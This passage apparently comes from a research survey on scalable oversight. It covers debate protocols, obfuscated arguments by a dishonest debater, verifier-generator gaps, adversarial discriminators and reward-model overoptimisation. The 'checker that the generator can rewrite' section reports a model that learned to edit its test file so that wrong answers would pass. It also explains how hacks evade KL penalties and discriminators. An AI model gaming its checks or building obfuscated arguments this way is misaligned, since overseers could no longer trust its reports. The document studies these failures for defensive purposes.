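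An *interactive proof* replaces the written certificate with questions. Suppose a prover claims she can tell two brands of cola apart, and the judge can't. The judge secretly pours one at random and asks which it is. A prover who is only guessing has about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row, so the judge can confirm the skill without having it. Interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The result assumes a prover with unlimited computing power, a judge whose random choices the prover can't predict, and a question in exact mathematical form.

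Debate, the proposal of Irving and colleagues, gives the judge two provers who argue against each other. Let $H$ be the judge's procedure, $q$ the question and $x_0, x_1, \ldots$ the statements that Alice and Bob make in turn. Alice wins under perfect play if

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1,$$

that is, if she has an opening such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further reply, and so on until the judge agrees with her. Irving and colleagues showed that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play produces the right answer.

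One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

1. Alice has to divide her count, and says that there are four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob points to the upper half.
2. She says that there is one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob again points to the upper half.
3. She says that there is one in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob points to 14–15.
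4. She has to name a prime there and picks 15. The judge finds that 15 = 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

The judge only had to add small numbers and test one number for primality. Each round halves the range, so a debate about all numbers of up to 100 bits would take about 100 rounds.

Debate also requires little of the judge's time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits of a debate the judge must read. If a circuit of $s$ logic gates can compute the answer, $\log_2 s + 3$ bits are enough. Alice writes down every gate's output, Bob points to one that is wrong, and the judge reads Bob's pointer, that gate's output and its two inputs. For a million gates, this comes to about 23 bits.

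Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call their complexity classes "analogies only", and leave it to experiments to determine whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. They also note that debate is useless if the decisive fact, such as the result of a coin flip, stays hidden. Bob must also be able to find the error. He can do this in a circuit by redoing the calculation, but he may have no such method for a long argument about physics or software.

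### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this an *obfuscated argument*.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is known to be a product of primes but that nobody can factor. The honest debater cites a primality test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify which one would be able to factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise insist that the honest proof contains an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano think that a judge could see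 through this particular case, but they found no similar way to see through the arguments about physics.

Whether random checks help depends on how many errors it takes to ruin the argument. If one false step is enough to ruin a 1,000-step argument, 100 random checks have a 10% chance of finding it. If it takes 100 false steps, 30 random checks will find at least one about 96% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support arguments that are small or take many errors to ruin, but that many important decisions have no such argument behind them. In complexity theory, limiting the debaters to polynomial time reduces the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can also make random choices.

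### Outputs without a short certificate

An input that crashes a program is a short proof that the program can crash, but there may be no short proof that a program never crashes, because that claim covers every possible input. This is a problem for oversight, where people usually want to know that an output has no hidden faults. Debate can help by asking an opponent to find an input that causes a crash, but how reassuring a failed search is depends on how good the opponent is at searching.

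Expert judgement is even harder to check. Barnes and Christiano point out that long experience often justifies experts in being 90% confident, although they couldn't write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that even if an AI system reaches its answer through a short computation, the version that people could check may be too long for the system to write out.

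*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of advantage a judge can have. A *computational* advantage is the kind found in NP problems, whose solutions can be checked quickly even if they are hard to find. A *factual* advantage lets a judge recognise a name it could not recall. An *aesthetic* advantage lets people recognise great prose that they could never write. A model with good taste might be useful for overseeing essays, but there is no objective measurement to confirm that its taste is good.

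### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents one of the two main theoretical responses to obfuscated arguments. In its protocols, the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the entire argument in a form that people can judge. For a large change to a program, this would mean writing documentation that answers every plausible criticism in advance.

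Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, avoid this by giving Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the flaw, only to estimate how likely the parts of the argument are to be true:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
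3. Alice earns a reward if these probabilities conflict with Bob's earlier estimate for the main claim and she correctly predicted the direction of his error.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the next round breaks it down in the same way. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

Suppose Alice argues for a false conclusion from ten subclaims that must all hold. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. By his estimates, the conclusion is certainly false, although each subclaim is 90% likely to be true. If Alice picks a subclaim and bets that his estimate is wrong, she gains nothing on average, because whichever one she picks will be true 90% of the time, as Bob said.

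But Bob can give the same estimates when all ten subclaims are true. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion, but an honest Alice can show only that he was off by 0.1 on one subclaim. The proof requires *stability* to guarantee her a reasonable reward. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. For ten subclaims that must all hold, $\rho$ is 10. If the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do, $\rho$ is only 4, however many studies there are.

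With $d$ levels of subclaims below the original question, an honest Alice with a stable argument can expect a reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on nearly all questions. For any strategy she might use, there is an estimator who holds her average reward to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta.$$

With three levels, $1/\rho^{d+1}$ is 1/256 for $\rho = 4$ and 1/10,000 for $\rho = 10$. The error term $\eta$ has to be smaller than this for honesty to be the better strategy, and a smaller $\eta$ requires a larger estimator. In the proof, Bob's size is proportional to $q\,2^{3q}/\eta^2$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per round. Going from two subclaims to ten raises $q\,2^{3q}$ from 128 to about 11 billion. This is an upper bound, so a practical estimator might be far smaller.

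The guarantee has other conditions:

- An honest Alice must know the right answer to every subclaim she uses.
- The proof builds Bob out of calls to Alice's own strategy, so it doesn't cover an estimator who is much weaker than the prover. The capability gap it bridges is the one between the debaters and the human judge.
- It shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training would find one. The construction uses the true answers, which might take exponential computing power to obtain.
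- The final human judgements have to be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error as an open problem.

A revision of July 2026 also corrected an error in the main theorem, which came from an earlier definition of stability.

If Alice has only an unstable argument, she loses whether or not she is right. This is a safe way to fail, but the protocol rejects honest unstable arguments along with obfuscated ones, and Barnes and Christiano were looking for a way to tell the two apart. Mathematical proofs may be unstable in this sense, since one false step can invalidate the whole proof, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software check those instead.

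### Measuring the gap between two models

Complexity theory describes how difficulty grows with the size of a problem. It can't predict whether a given model will catch another model's mistakes. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined a quantity that researchers can measure for any generator $f$ and verifier $g$. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of the generator's outputs, for example the share of correct answers. Let $f[w(\hat{u}_g)]$ be the same outputs after reweighting by the verifier's scores $\hat{u}_g$, where the weighting rule $w$ may simply discard low-scoring ones. The *generation-verification gap* is the improvement:

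$$\mathrm{gap}(f, g) = J(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J(f).$$

If a generator gets 60 of 100 answers right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, then 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones pass. About 82% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 60% of all the answers, so the gap is 22 percentage points. The *relative gap* divides the improvement on each problem by the room for improvement. If all problems are alike, the room for improvement is 40 points, and the relative gap is 22/40, or about 0.55.

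Song and colleagues found that the gap grew with the computing power used to train the verifier and shrank with that used to train the generator. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined the errors behind this pattern by having 15 models judge one another's answers to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Verifiers rejected a much smaller share of wrong answers when the generator was stronger. The experiment did not train generators against verifiers, so the stronger generators' mistakes were harder to detect even without pressure to hide them.

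A more capable verifier does not always help. Zhou and colleagues found that on problems of medium difficulty, verification improved steadily with the verifier's own problem-solving skill. On easy problems it levelled off, and on hard ones extra skill helped only within limits. In some cases GPT-4o helped no more than a model with 7 billion parameters.

The benefit of checking also depends on the task. Song and colleagues tested the Qwen-2 models on small sudoku puzzles, whose solutions are easy to check. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts added 17 points. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 2.1% and gained nothing from filtering, because it couldn't carry out even this easy check reliably. On trivia questions, filtering improved accuracy by less than one point at every model size, probably because a model that doesn't know a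 fact can't recognise it in its own answers either.

Davidson and colleagues taught eight models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease, and tested the models throughout training. The models could tell right answers from wrong ones before they could produce the right ones, and this gap usually closed with more training. It opened again when the models trained on unrelated facts, because they lost the ability to produce the answers faster than the ability to recognise them. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, verifying facts better than they recalled them when the facts had received moderate coverage.

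The two results are compatible because Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers, whereas the models in the trivia test had to judge their own mistakes. The gap between checking facts and producing them also seems to depend on how often a model has seen those facts. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an old fact with a new one, the models produced only the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers, so an overseer in that state would approve outdated answers.

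Models are sometimes better at producing outputs than at judging them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) discusses an earlier finding that language models were better at writing test oracles, the parts of software tests that define the correct result, than at telling correct oracles from incorrect ones. In the paper's own experiments, models were better at judging than producing, but producing meant listing every acceptable answer. Writing one correct oracle takes much less work, and a model can write one in which it has high confidence, whereas a judge has to assess whatever others have written.

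### Training a model only to verify

If checking answers were a separate skill from producing them, developers could keep an overseer ahead of the model it oversees by training that skill alone. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen2.5 at each of three sizes. They rewarded one version for solving mathematics problems and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right, using an answer key to check its judgments. Both versions then solved problems from six benchmarks and judged another model's solutions.

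| Parameters | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to verify | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The models trained only to verify solved about as many problems as those trained to solve them. Their solutions were also shorter, averaging 1,152 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 4,458 at 7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models detect their own mistakes while working. They support this with an experiment in which GPT-4.1 inserted errors into partly finished solutions. The model trained to verify recovered from the errors more often than the one trained to solve.

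They also conclude that learning to solve problems does not improve verification. This holds for the two smaller models, but at 7 billion parameters, training to solve improved verification almost as much as training to verify did. They tested no larger models and no tasks outside mathematics, so it is unclear which pattern would hold for the systems that most need oversight.

The result means that training a better verifier can also produce a better generator. This happens automatically if one network both generates and verifies. A generator that can catch its own errors will correct some of them before answering, and the remaining errors are presumably ones that a verifier of similar skill would miss. If the networks are separate, training the verifier leaves the generator unchanged, but the developer now has a second model that is good at solving problems, and its outputs may need oversight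 too.

A generator can also gain the benefit of checking by training on checked answers. Song and colleagues had models filter their own answers to mathematics problems and then train on the ones that passed. The gap between checking and generating fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. By then the models had learned what they could from their own verdicts, and some had settled on wrong answers.

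### An advantage of the task or of the pair

Some of a verifier's advantage comes from the task itself. Multiplying two proposed factors takes the same effort whoever proposed them, and training can't help a generator find wrong factors with the right product. This advantage lasts as long as the verifier can carry out the check and the check covers everything people care about.

The rest of the verifier's advantage depends on which two models are paired. A verifier may be larger than the generator, have more factual knowledge, or have learned to recognise that generator's typical mistakes. This kind of advantage can disappear as the generator grows, trains on the verifier's verdicts, or learns to check its own outputs.

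The generation-verification gap can shrink whether or not the verifier is losing its advantage. With a perfect check, the gap falls from 40 points to 5 as a generator improves from 60% to 95% correct, because fewer errors are left to remove. With a learned verifier, the gap may fall because the verifier accepts a larger share of the errors. That share distinguishes the two cases, since it stays at zero for a perfect check and rises for a verifier that is losing its advantage, but measuring it requires ground truth.

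## What happens when a language model is trained to fool a discriminator?

Measuring how many errors a verifier accepts requires ground truth, but training a discriminator requires only labels for where each text came from. Anyone with a collection of good texts can therefore train a language model against a discriminator, and several groups did so in 2025 and 2026. Their systems teach style well, and one stopped a generator from exploiting a faulty checker, but resemblance to good texts is a poor substitute for correctness.

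### Why text needs reinforcement learning

A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next word, drawing one at random and repeating. The discriminator receives only the words drawn. Suppose the model answers a question with "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, and the discriminator scores these answers 0.2 and 0.7. If a small change to the parameters moves the 60% to 59.9%, the next draw will almost certainly be the same word, with the same score. Derivatives of the score therefore can't pass back through the random draw to the parameters.

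The average score still changes smoothly. If $p$ is the probability of "yes", the average is $0.2p + 0.7(1-p)$, which rises by 0.005 when $p$ falls by 0.01. *Policy-gradient* methods climb this average with the help of an identity:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[D(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[D(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that a generator with parameters $\theta$ writes the text $y$. The right-hand side needs the discriminator's score but not its slope. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, accordingly treat the score as a reward and leave the rest to reinforcement learning. They use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. The signal is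 coarser than an image generator's, because a whole story gets a single number with no indication of which sentences earned it.

### From imitation to reward

Using a discriminator's output as a reward goes back to Ho and Ermon. The simplest way to learn from an expert's examples is to predict the expert's next action, or next word, in each situation. They point out that this tends to work only with large amounts of data, because errors compound. One mistake puts the learner in a situation the examples don't cover, where it is more likely to make another.

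*Inverse reinforcement learning* avoids this by looking for a reward function under which the expert scores higher than any other policy, then training a policy on that reward. It is slow because many versions rerun reinforcement learning from scratch each time they adjust the reward function.

Ho and Ermon worked out what this procedure is really aiming for. They described a policy $\pi$ by its *occupancy measure*,

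$$\rho_\pi(s, a) = \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi),$$

which is roughly how often the policy reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. The factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next word. They proved that if the reward function can be anything at all, the policy that comes out has exactly the expert's occupancy measure.

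The task is therefore to match two distributions, which adversarial training does. Using it for this purpose is called *adversarial imitation learning*. Exact matching would be useless in practice because it would forbid every action missing from the finite set of examples. Ho and Ermon therefore penalise differences smoothly instead.

### Correctness multiplied by resemblance

*Right in the Right Way* combines a discriminator with an automatic check. Its method is called VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning), and the reward for output $y$ to prompt $x$ is

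$$R(x, y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ passes the check}] \cdot D(\phi(y), x).$$

The model's reward is 0 if its output is wrong; otherwise, it is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output came from the reference collection. The filter $\phi$ determines which features of the output reach the discriminator. In bug fixing, for example, it removes the model's reasoning and leaves only the finished code.

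Using $D$ itself as the reward for a correct answer ensures that the answer never earns less than the 0 given for failing the check. With the log-odds, $\log(D/(1-D))$, which is another natural choice, a correct answer with $D = 0.2$ would earn −1.39, so the generator would do better by failing the check. Because $D$ stays between 0 and 1, it also makes the training signal less noisy.

If the discriminator is optimal for the current generator, the expected reward works out to

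$$\alpha \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4}\Delta\right), \qquad \Delta = \sum_z \frac{(\rho(z) - \pi(z))^2}{\rho(z) + \pi(z)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of outputs that pass, and $\rho(z)$ and $\pi(z)$ are the frequencies of feature $z$ in the reference collection and among the passing outputs. $\Delta$ runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that share no features. The researchers describe resemblance as secondary to correctness in this scheme, which is true for a single output, because resemblance cannot make up for a wrong answer, but not on average. A generator that passes 60% of the time with perfect resemblance earns 0.30, while one that passes 90% of the time with $\Delta = 1$ earns 0.225. Training can therefore sacrifice some correct answers for style.

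The researchers first trained the discriminator alone for 20 steps so that the generator never had to learn from an untrained one. They trained it only on outputs that had passed the check, which kept it from relying on errors the check already catches. To keep it from forgetting, they drew half of each batch of generated examples from the most recent passing outputs and half from a random sample of all passing outputs since training began.

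They also updated the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest batch was below 80%. Goodfellow had argued in 2016 against limiting the discriminator in this way, but his remedy for a vanishing gradient was a different loss for the generator, whereas VARL uses $D$ itself as the reward. If the discriminator gave every generated answer a probability near 0.001, a right answer would receive barely more reward than a wrong one. GRPO normally rescales the rewards in a group to a standard spread, which would magnify such small differences, but the researchers had removed that step.

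### Bug fixes and stories

For bug fixing, the researchers used 22,000 faulty Python programs from programming contests, each with a human-written fix. The generator was a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and software tests checked its fixes. The prompt told it not to rewrite everything from scratch, but a generator trained on the tests alone learned to do that anyway. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as high as training on the tests alone, while keeping edits about as small as the human ones.

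A generator trained only on the discriminator's reward also made small edits, but its accuracy did not improve. The researchers explain that the size of an edit is visible in the examples, whereas correctness is only implicit. If the discriminator had easily learned to recognize correctness, its reward would have worked as a verifier.

Stories have no tests to pass, so the check was whether Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite preferred the generated story to a human one posted on Reddit. A different model, GPT-5.5, evaluated the results. VARL raised the generator's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on Flash-Lite's preference alone did slightly better, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones, and about 30% were overwritten, a fault that was almost absent under every other method. The generator had apparently learned to repeat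 a few features that Flash-Lite preferred.

A discriminator discourages this kind of repetition. If tone were the only feature and half the generated stories were ominous, an optimal discriminator would give an ominous story a score of $0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) \approx 0.17$ and any other story $0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) \approx 0.64$.

When the discriminator received whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the generator's stories swung up and down during training. Training was steadier and the reward higher when the discriminator received short descriptions of plot, style and tone written by Gemini. Using descriptions means that someone has to decide beforehand which kinds of resemblance count. A fault that the descriptions leave out, such as a plagiarised paragraph, cannot affect the score.

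### A checker that the generator can rewrite

The third task was an arithmetic puzzle with a deliberate security hole. The generator had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, for example 3, 5 and 7 to make 22. It received a solution file to fill in and a test file to return unchanged. The checker ran the returned test on the returned solution, so a generator could pass by editing the test to accept anything. The researchers measured hacking as the share of outputs that passed the returned test minus the share that passed the original one.

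OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the reference solutions, and 10% of them contained the same hack. The generator, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, first learned to imitate these solutions. When it then trained on the checker alone, it soon stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the test instead.

The usual defence is to penalise the generator more the further it drifts from its starting point, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models. The researchers tried no penalty and two strengths of penalty, and the hacking rate stayed above 96% in all three cases. With VARL, it fell to 1%, and the share of puzzles the generator really solved rose from 20% to 60%, almost as high as for a generator trained on the original tests.

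The penalty probably failed because it compares the two models word by word. A hacked answer can reuse most of the words and local patterns of an honest one, so the penalty on it is small. The discriminator judges the output as a whole. Multiplying the two rewards also mattered. If a hack passes the check and the discriminator scores it 0.05, its total reward is 0.05 with multiplication but 1.05 with addition, which is more than an honest failure could ever receive. Adding the rewards worked about as well as multiplying them in bug fixing, but much worse in this task.

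A discriminator can suppress a hack that also appears in its reference examples, because its score depends on how much more often the generator hacks than the reference does. If hacks make up 10% of the reference examples and all of the generator's passing outputs, the optimal score is $0.1/(0.1+1) \approx 0.09$ for a hack and 1 for an honest solution.

The same arithmetic helps explain why hacking under VARL rose briefly near step 30, then fell back almost to zero. The researchers hypothesize that once hacks became common, the discriminator learned to classify them as the generator's work, which lowered their reward. When 5% of passing outputs are hacks, the optimal score for a hack is 0.67, and hacks always pass the check while honest attempts often fail. At 50%, the optimal score falls to 0.17. On this account, the discriminator can suppress a new trick only after the generator has used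 it often. This delay is harmless in an arithmetic puzzle, but it would do harm if the outputs had real effects during training.

VARL can create pressure against reward hacking if the reference examples show the desired behaviour, but the researchers do not claim that it will always prevent hacking. They also write that their engineering reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it, and that they assumed both an automatic check and a moderate number of examples. The hack was easy to spot, since anyone comparing the returned test file with the original would have found it.

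### Discriminators without a checker

Related systems rely on the discriminator alone. Chi and colleagues introduced *generative adversarial distillation*, in which a small "student" model learns to answer like a proprietary "teacher", GPT-5-Chat, from the teacher's text alone. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) keeps this design and adds old student answers to the discriminator's training data. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) presents RARO (relativistic adversarial reasoning optimization), which teaches a model mathematics and poetry from expert answers. Its discriminator, the *critic*, writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

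| System | Reference | What the discriminator compares | Old outputs in its training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| VARL | Human fixes and stories, o4-mini's puzzle solutions | Single outputs, after filtering | Half from the latest outputs, half from the whole run |
| Generative adversarial distillation | GPT-5-Chat's answers | Scores of two answers to the same prompt | None |
| Persistent negatives | GPT-5-Chat's answers | Scores of two answers to the same prompt | Half, from the last 16 steps or so |
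| RARO | Correct answers, published poems | Two answers side by side, with ties allowed | Half, from the whole run |

In generative adversarial distillation, the discriminator gives the teacher's answer $y_T$ and the student's answer $y_S$ a score each, and trains to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(D(y_T) - D(y_S)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability. Only the difference between answers to the same prompt counts, as in the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for human preferences. On a scale where 50 means parity with reference answers from GPT-4o, which also did the scoring, a 3-billion-parameter student reached 48.9 with this loss and 47.9 with separate labels for each answer.

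Chi and colleagues found that both models need a warm-up. When both were warmed up for one full pass through the data, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8. When only the discriminator had no warm-up, the student scored 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 it reached by copying the teacher's answers. Giving a 3-billion-parameter student a larger discriminator, with 7 billion parameters, lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8. Chi and colleagues conclude that the two models should be balanced, but they tested only two sizes, so other explanations are possible.

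One experiment compared a frozen discriminator with one that kept learning. The frozen one had trained for two epochs on the outputs of a fixed student. After about 300 steps against it, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that had little in common with the teacher's. Training against the discriminator that kept learning stayed stable for thousands of steps.

#### Remembering old answers

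Ma and colleagues showed that the discriminator's optimal score in this setup is

$$\log \frac{\tau(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $\tau$ is the teacher's distribution, $q$ is the distribution of the student answers in the training data, and $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. Mixing old answers into $q$ therefore changes what the generator gets rewarded for.

In their example, there are two kinds of answer, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time, and the current student only 20%. With fresh answers alone, A's score is higher than B's by $\log 16 \approx 2.77$. If half the student answers instead come from recent versions that gave A and B equally often, A's share of the student answers rises to 35% and its lead shrinks to about 2.01. The reward still favours A, but it reacts less to the student's latest changes. As with replay in the image game, the score now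 partly corrects earlier versions of the student. Ma and colleagues prove that the old answers make the reward more accurate if they reduce its noise by more than they bias it, a condition that training may or may not meet.

In experiments with two student models, three judges and four sets of chat prompts, adding the old answers improved all 24 results, with average gains of 1.0 to 2.0 points, though the researchers caution that the 24 comparisons are not independent. In one run of 748 updates, the discriminator's accuracy on fresh answers fell below 50% six times without the old answers and once with them. Below 50%, the discriminator scores the student's answer above the teacher's more often than not, so its reward mostly pushes the student in the wrong direction.

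The discriminator told the students from the teacher with an average accuracy of about 90% in both cases. The students were therefore improving while it was still doing far better than guessing.

#### Allowing ties

In an earlier version of RARO, Cai and colleagues had the critic judge one answer at a time. Judging becomes harder as the generator's answers get closer to the expert's, and against a perfect generator the critic can only guess. The generator's rewards are then random, which made training unstable.

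In the revised task, the critic sees the expert's and the generator's answers to the same question, without being told which is which, and may declare a tie. In the mathematics experiments, the critic received a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a mistake, so it did best to declare a tie whenever it was less than 55% sure. The generator received 1 if the critic mistook its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. When the two answers were equally good, a tie therefore gave the generator a steady 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1. After about 150 training steps, the critic was declaring ties in around 70% of cases.

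Too many ties would also leave the generator with nothing to learn from, and this happened in two of the tests in which Cai and colleagues removed one component at a time:

| Version of RARO, 1.5 billion parameters | Accuracy on mathematics problems |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.3% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| One answer at a time | 36.9% |
| No reasoning by the critic | 35.9% |
| No old answers | 35.4% |

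Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the order of the lower rows may be due to chance. The training failures are more informative. The critic always output a tie when trained without reasoning. When old answers were left out of training, its reward began to swing wildly after about 300 steps. Cai and colleagues think the generator was cycling through tricks that the critic had forgotten, until the critic stopped distinguishing the answers and defaulted to ties.

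RARO comes close to training with an exact verifier. On puzzles that combine four numbers to make 24, models solved 54.4% with RARO, 57.7% with a verifier, and 40.7% after plain imitation. On general mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 57.5% with RARO and 66.2% with a verifier. Using the critic to pick the best of 16 answers in a knockout tournament raised the smallest model's accuracy to 53.6%.

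A likely reason is that the expert's answers to these problems are all correct. When only one of two answers is right, the critic can identify the expert's by working out which one that is, so resembling the expert is nearly the same as being correct. Poems have no correct answer to check against. In poetry training, both players' rewards oscillated, and Cai and colleagues report that the critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training. The poems still improved overall. GPT-5 preferred the largest model's poems to the published ones 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% after plain imitation.

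### What resemblance leaves out

Every discriminator described here rewards a generator for producing outputs that could have come from the reference collection. Ho and Ermon's theorem shows that if training works perfectly, the generator matches the expert's behaviour but does not surpass it. An optimal discriminator gives a score of 0 to anything that never occurs in the reference collection, whether it is nonsense or a better proof than any expert has written. Real discriminators generalise and may score the proof higher. But RARO's critic is rewarded for identifying the expert, so if it can recognise a superior answer as the generator's, it gets the most reward by marking that answer down.

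One result seems to contradict this. In Chi and colleagues' experiments, a 14-billion-parameter student scored 52.1, slightly above its teacher's 51.7. But the student's answers averaged 439 tokens, a third more than the teacher's 329, and language models used as judges may give higher scores to longer answers. The researchers also selected the student's checkpoint by its score from the same judge. VARL has a sounder way of going beyond its reference, because its automatic check rewards correct answers however rarely the reference contains them. The discriminator's factor still pulls the form of those answers back towards the reference.

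A discriminator also doesn't penalize faults that the generator produces no more often than the reference does. In the arithmetic puzzle, where 10% of the reference solutions were hacks, an optimal discriminator against a generator that hacks only 1% of the time would score a hack at 0.91 and an honest solution at 0.48, which would push the generator to hack more. The actual generator stayed at 1%, perhaps because the stored outputs included many hacks from around step 30, which kept the score for hacks low. If all of the reference solutions had contained the hack, no discriminator could have learned to penalize it.

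A wrong answer can resemble the reference more closely than a right one. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the probabilities that a teacher model assigned to a fixed set of solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. In pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, the correct one had the higher probability only 35% of the time, worse than chance. They suggest that the teacher's probabilities favour fluent but flawed reasoning over correct solutions in an unfamiliar style. This is indirect evidence about discriminators, because a discriminator's optimal score also depends on how often the student writes such a solution.

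Hong and colleagues trained a model of 4 billion parameters that started at 24.2% on the same competition. It gained 3.4 points from generative adversarial distillation. It gained 40.9 points when GPT-5.2 wrote a list of criteria for each problem, based on its own solutions and the student's, and then checked each of the student's solutions against the list. The comparison is not quite even, because Hong and colleagues gave every method the same one-epoch training recipe, whereas Chi and colleagues had used a warm-up epoch and two more. GPT-5.2 could also already judge mathematics, while the discriminator had to learn everything from examples. Most of the gain probably comes from that ability rather than from the criteria, since a single overall score from a judge model produced a gain of 38.3 points.

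## Does retraining the verifier or reward model alongside the generator prevent exploitation?

Unlike retraining a discriminator, retraining a verifier or reward model requires labels showing which outputs were good. Developers therefore typically collect people's judgements once, train the reward model on them and freeze it. Researchers have measured in detail what happens when a generator trains against a frozen reward model. Experiments in which the evaluator also learns are newer and smaller, and they differ in where the labels come from.

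### Optimising against a frozen reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a generator can raise a fixed reward model's score before true quality drops. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The generator then optimised a proxy's score while the gold model scored the results separately.

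The researchers used two methods of optimisation. In *best-of-n* sampling, the generator writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. For both, they measured how far the outputs had moved from the starting model by $d$, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and found that the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

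Here $\alpha$ describes how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Their values depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error. But they chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Take invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. In best-of-n sampling the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives:

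| Answers sampled | KL divergence | $d$ | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

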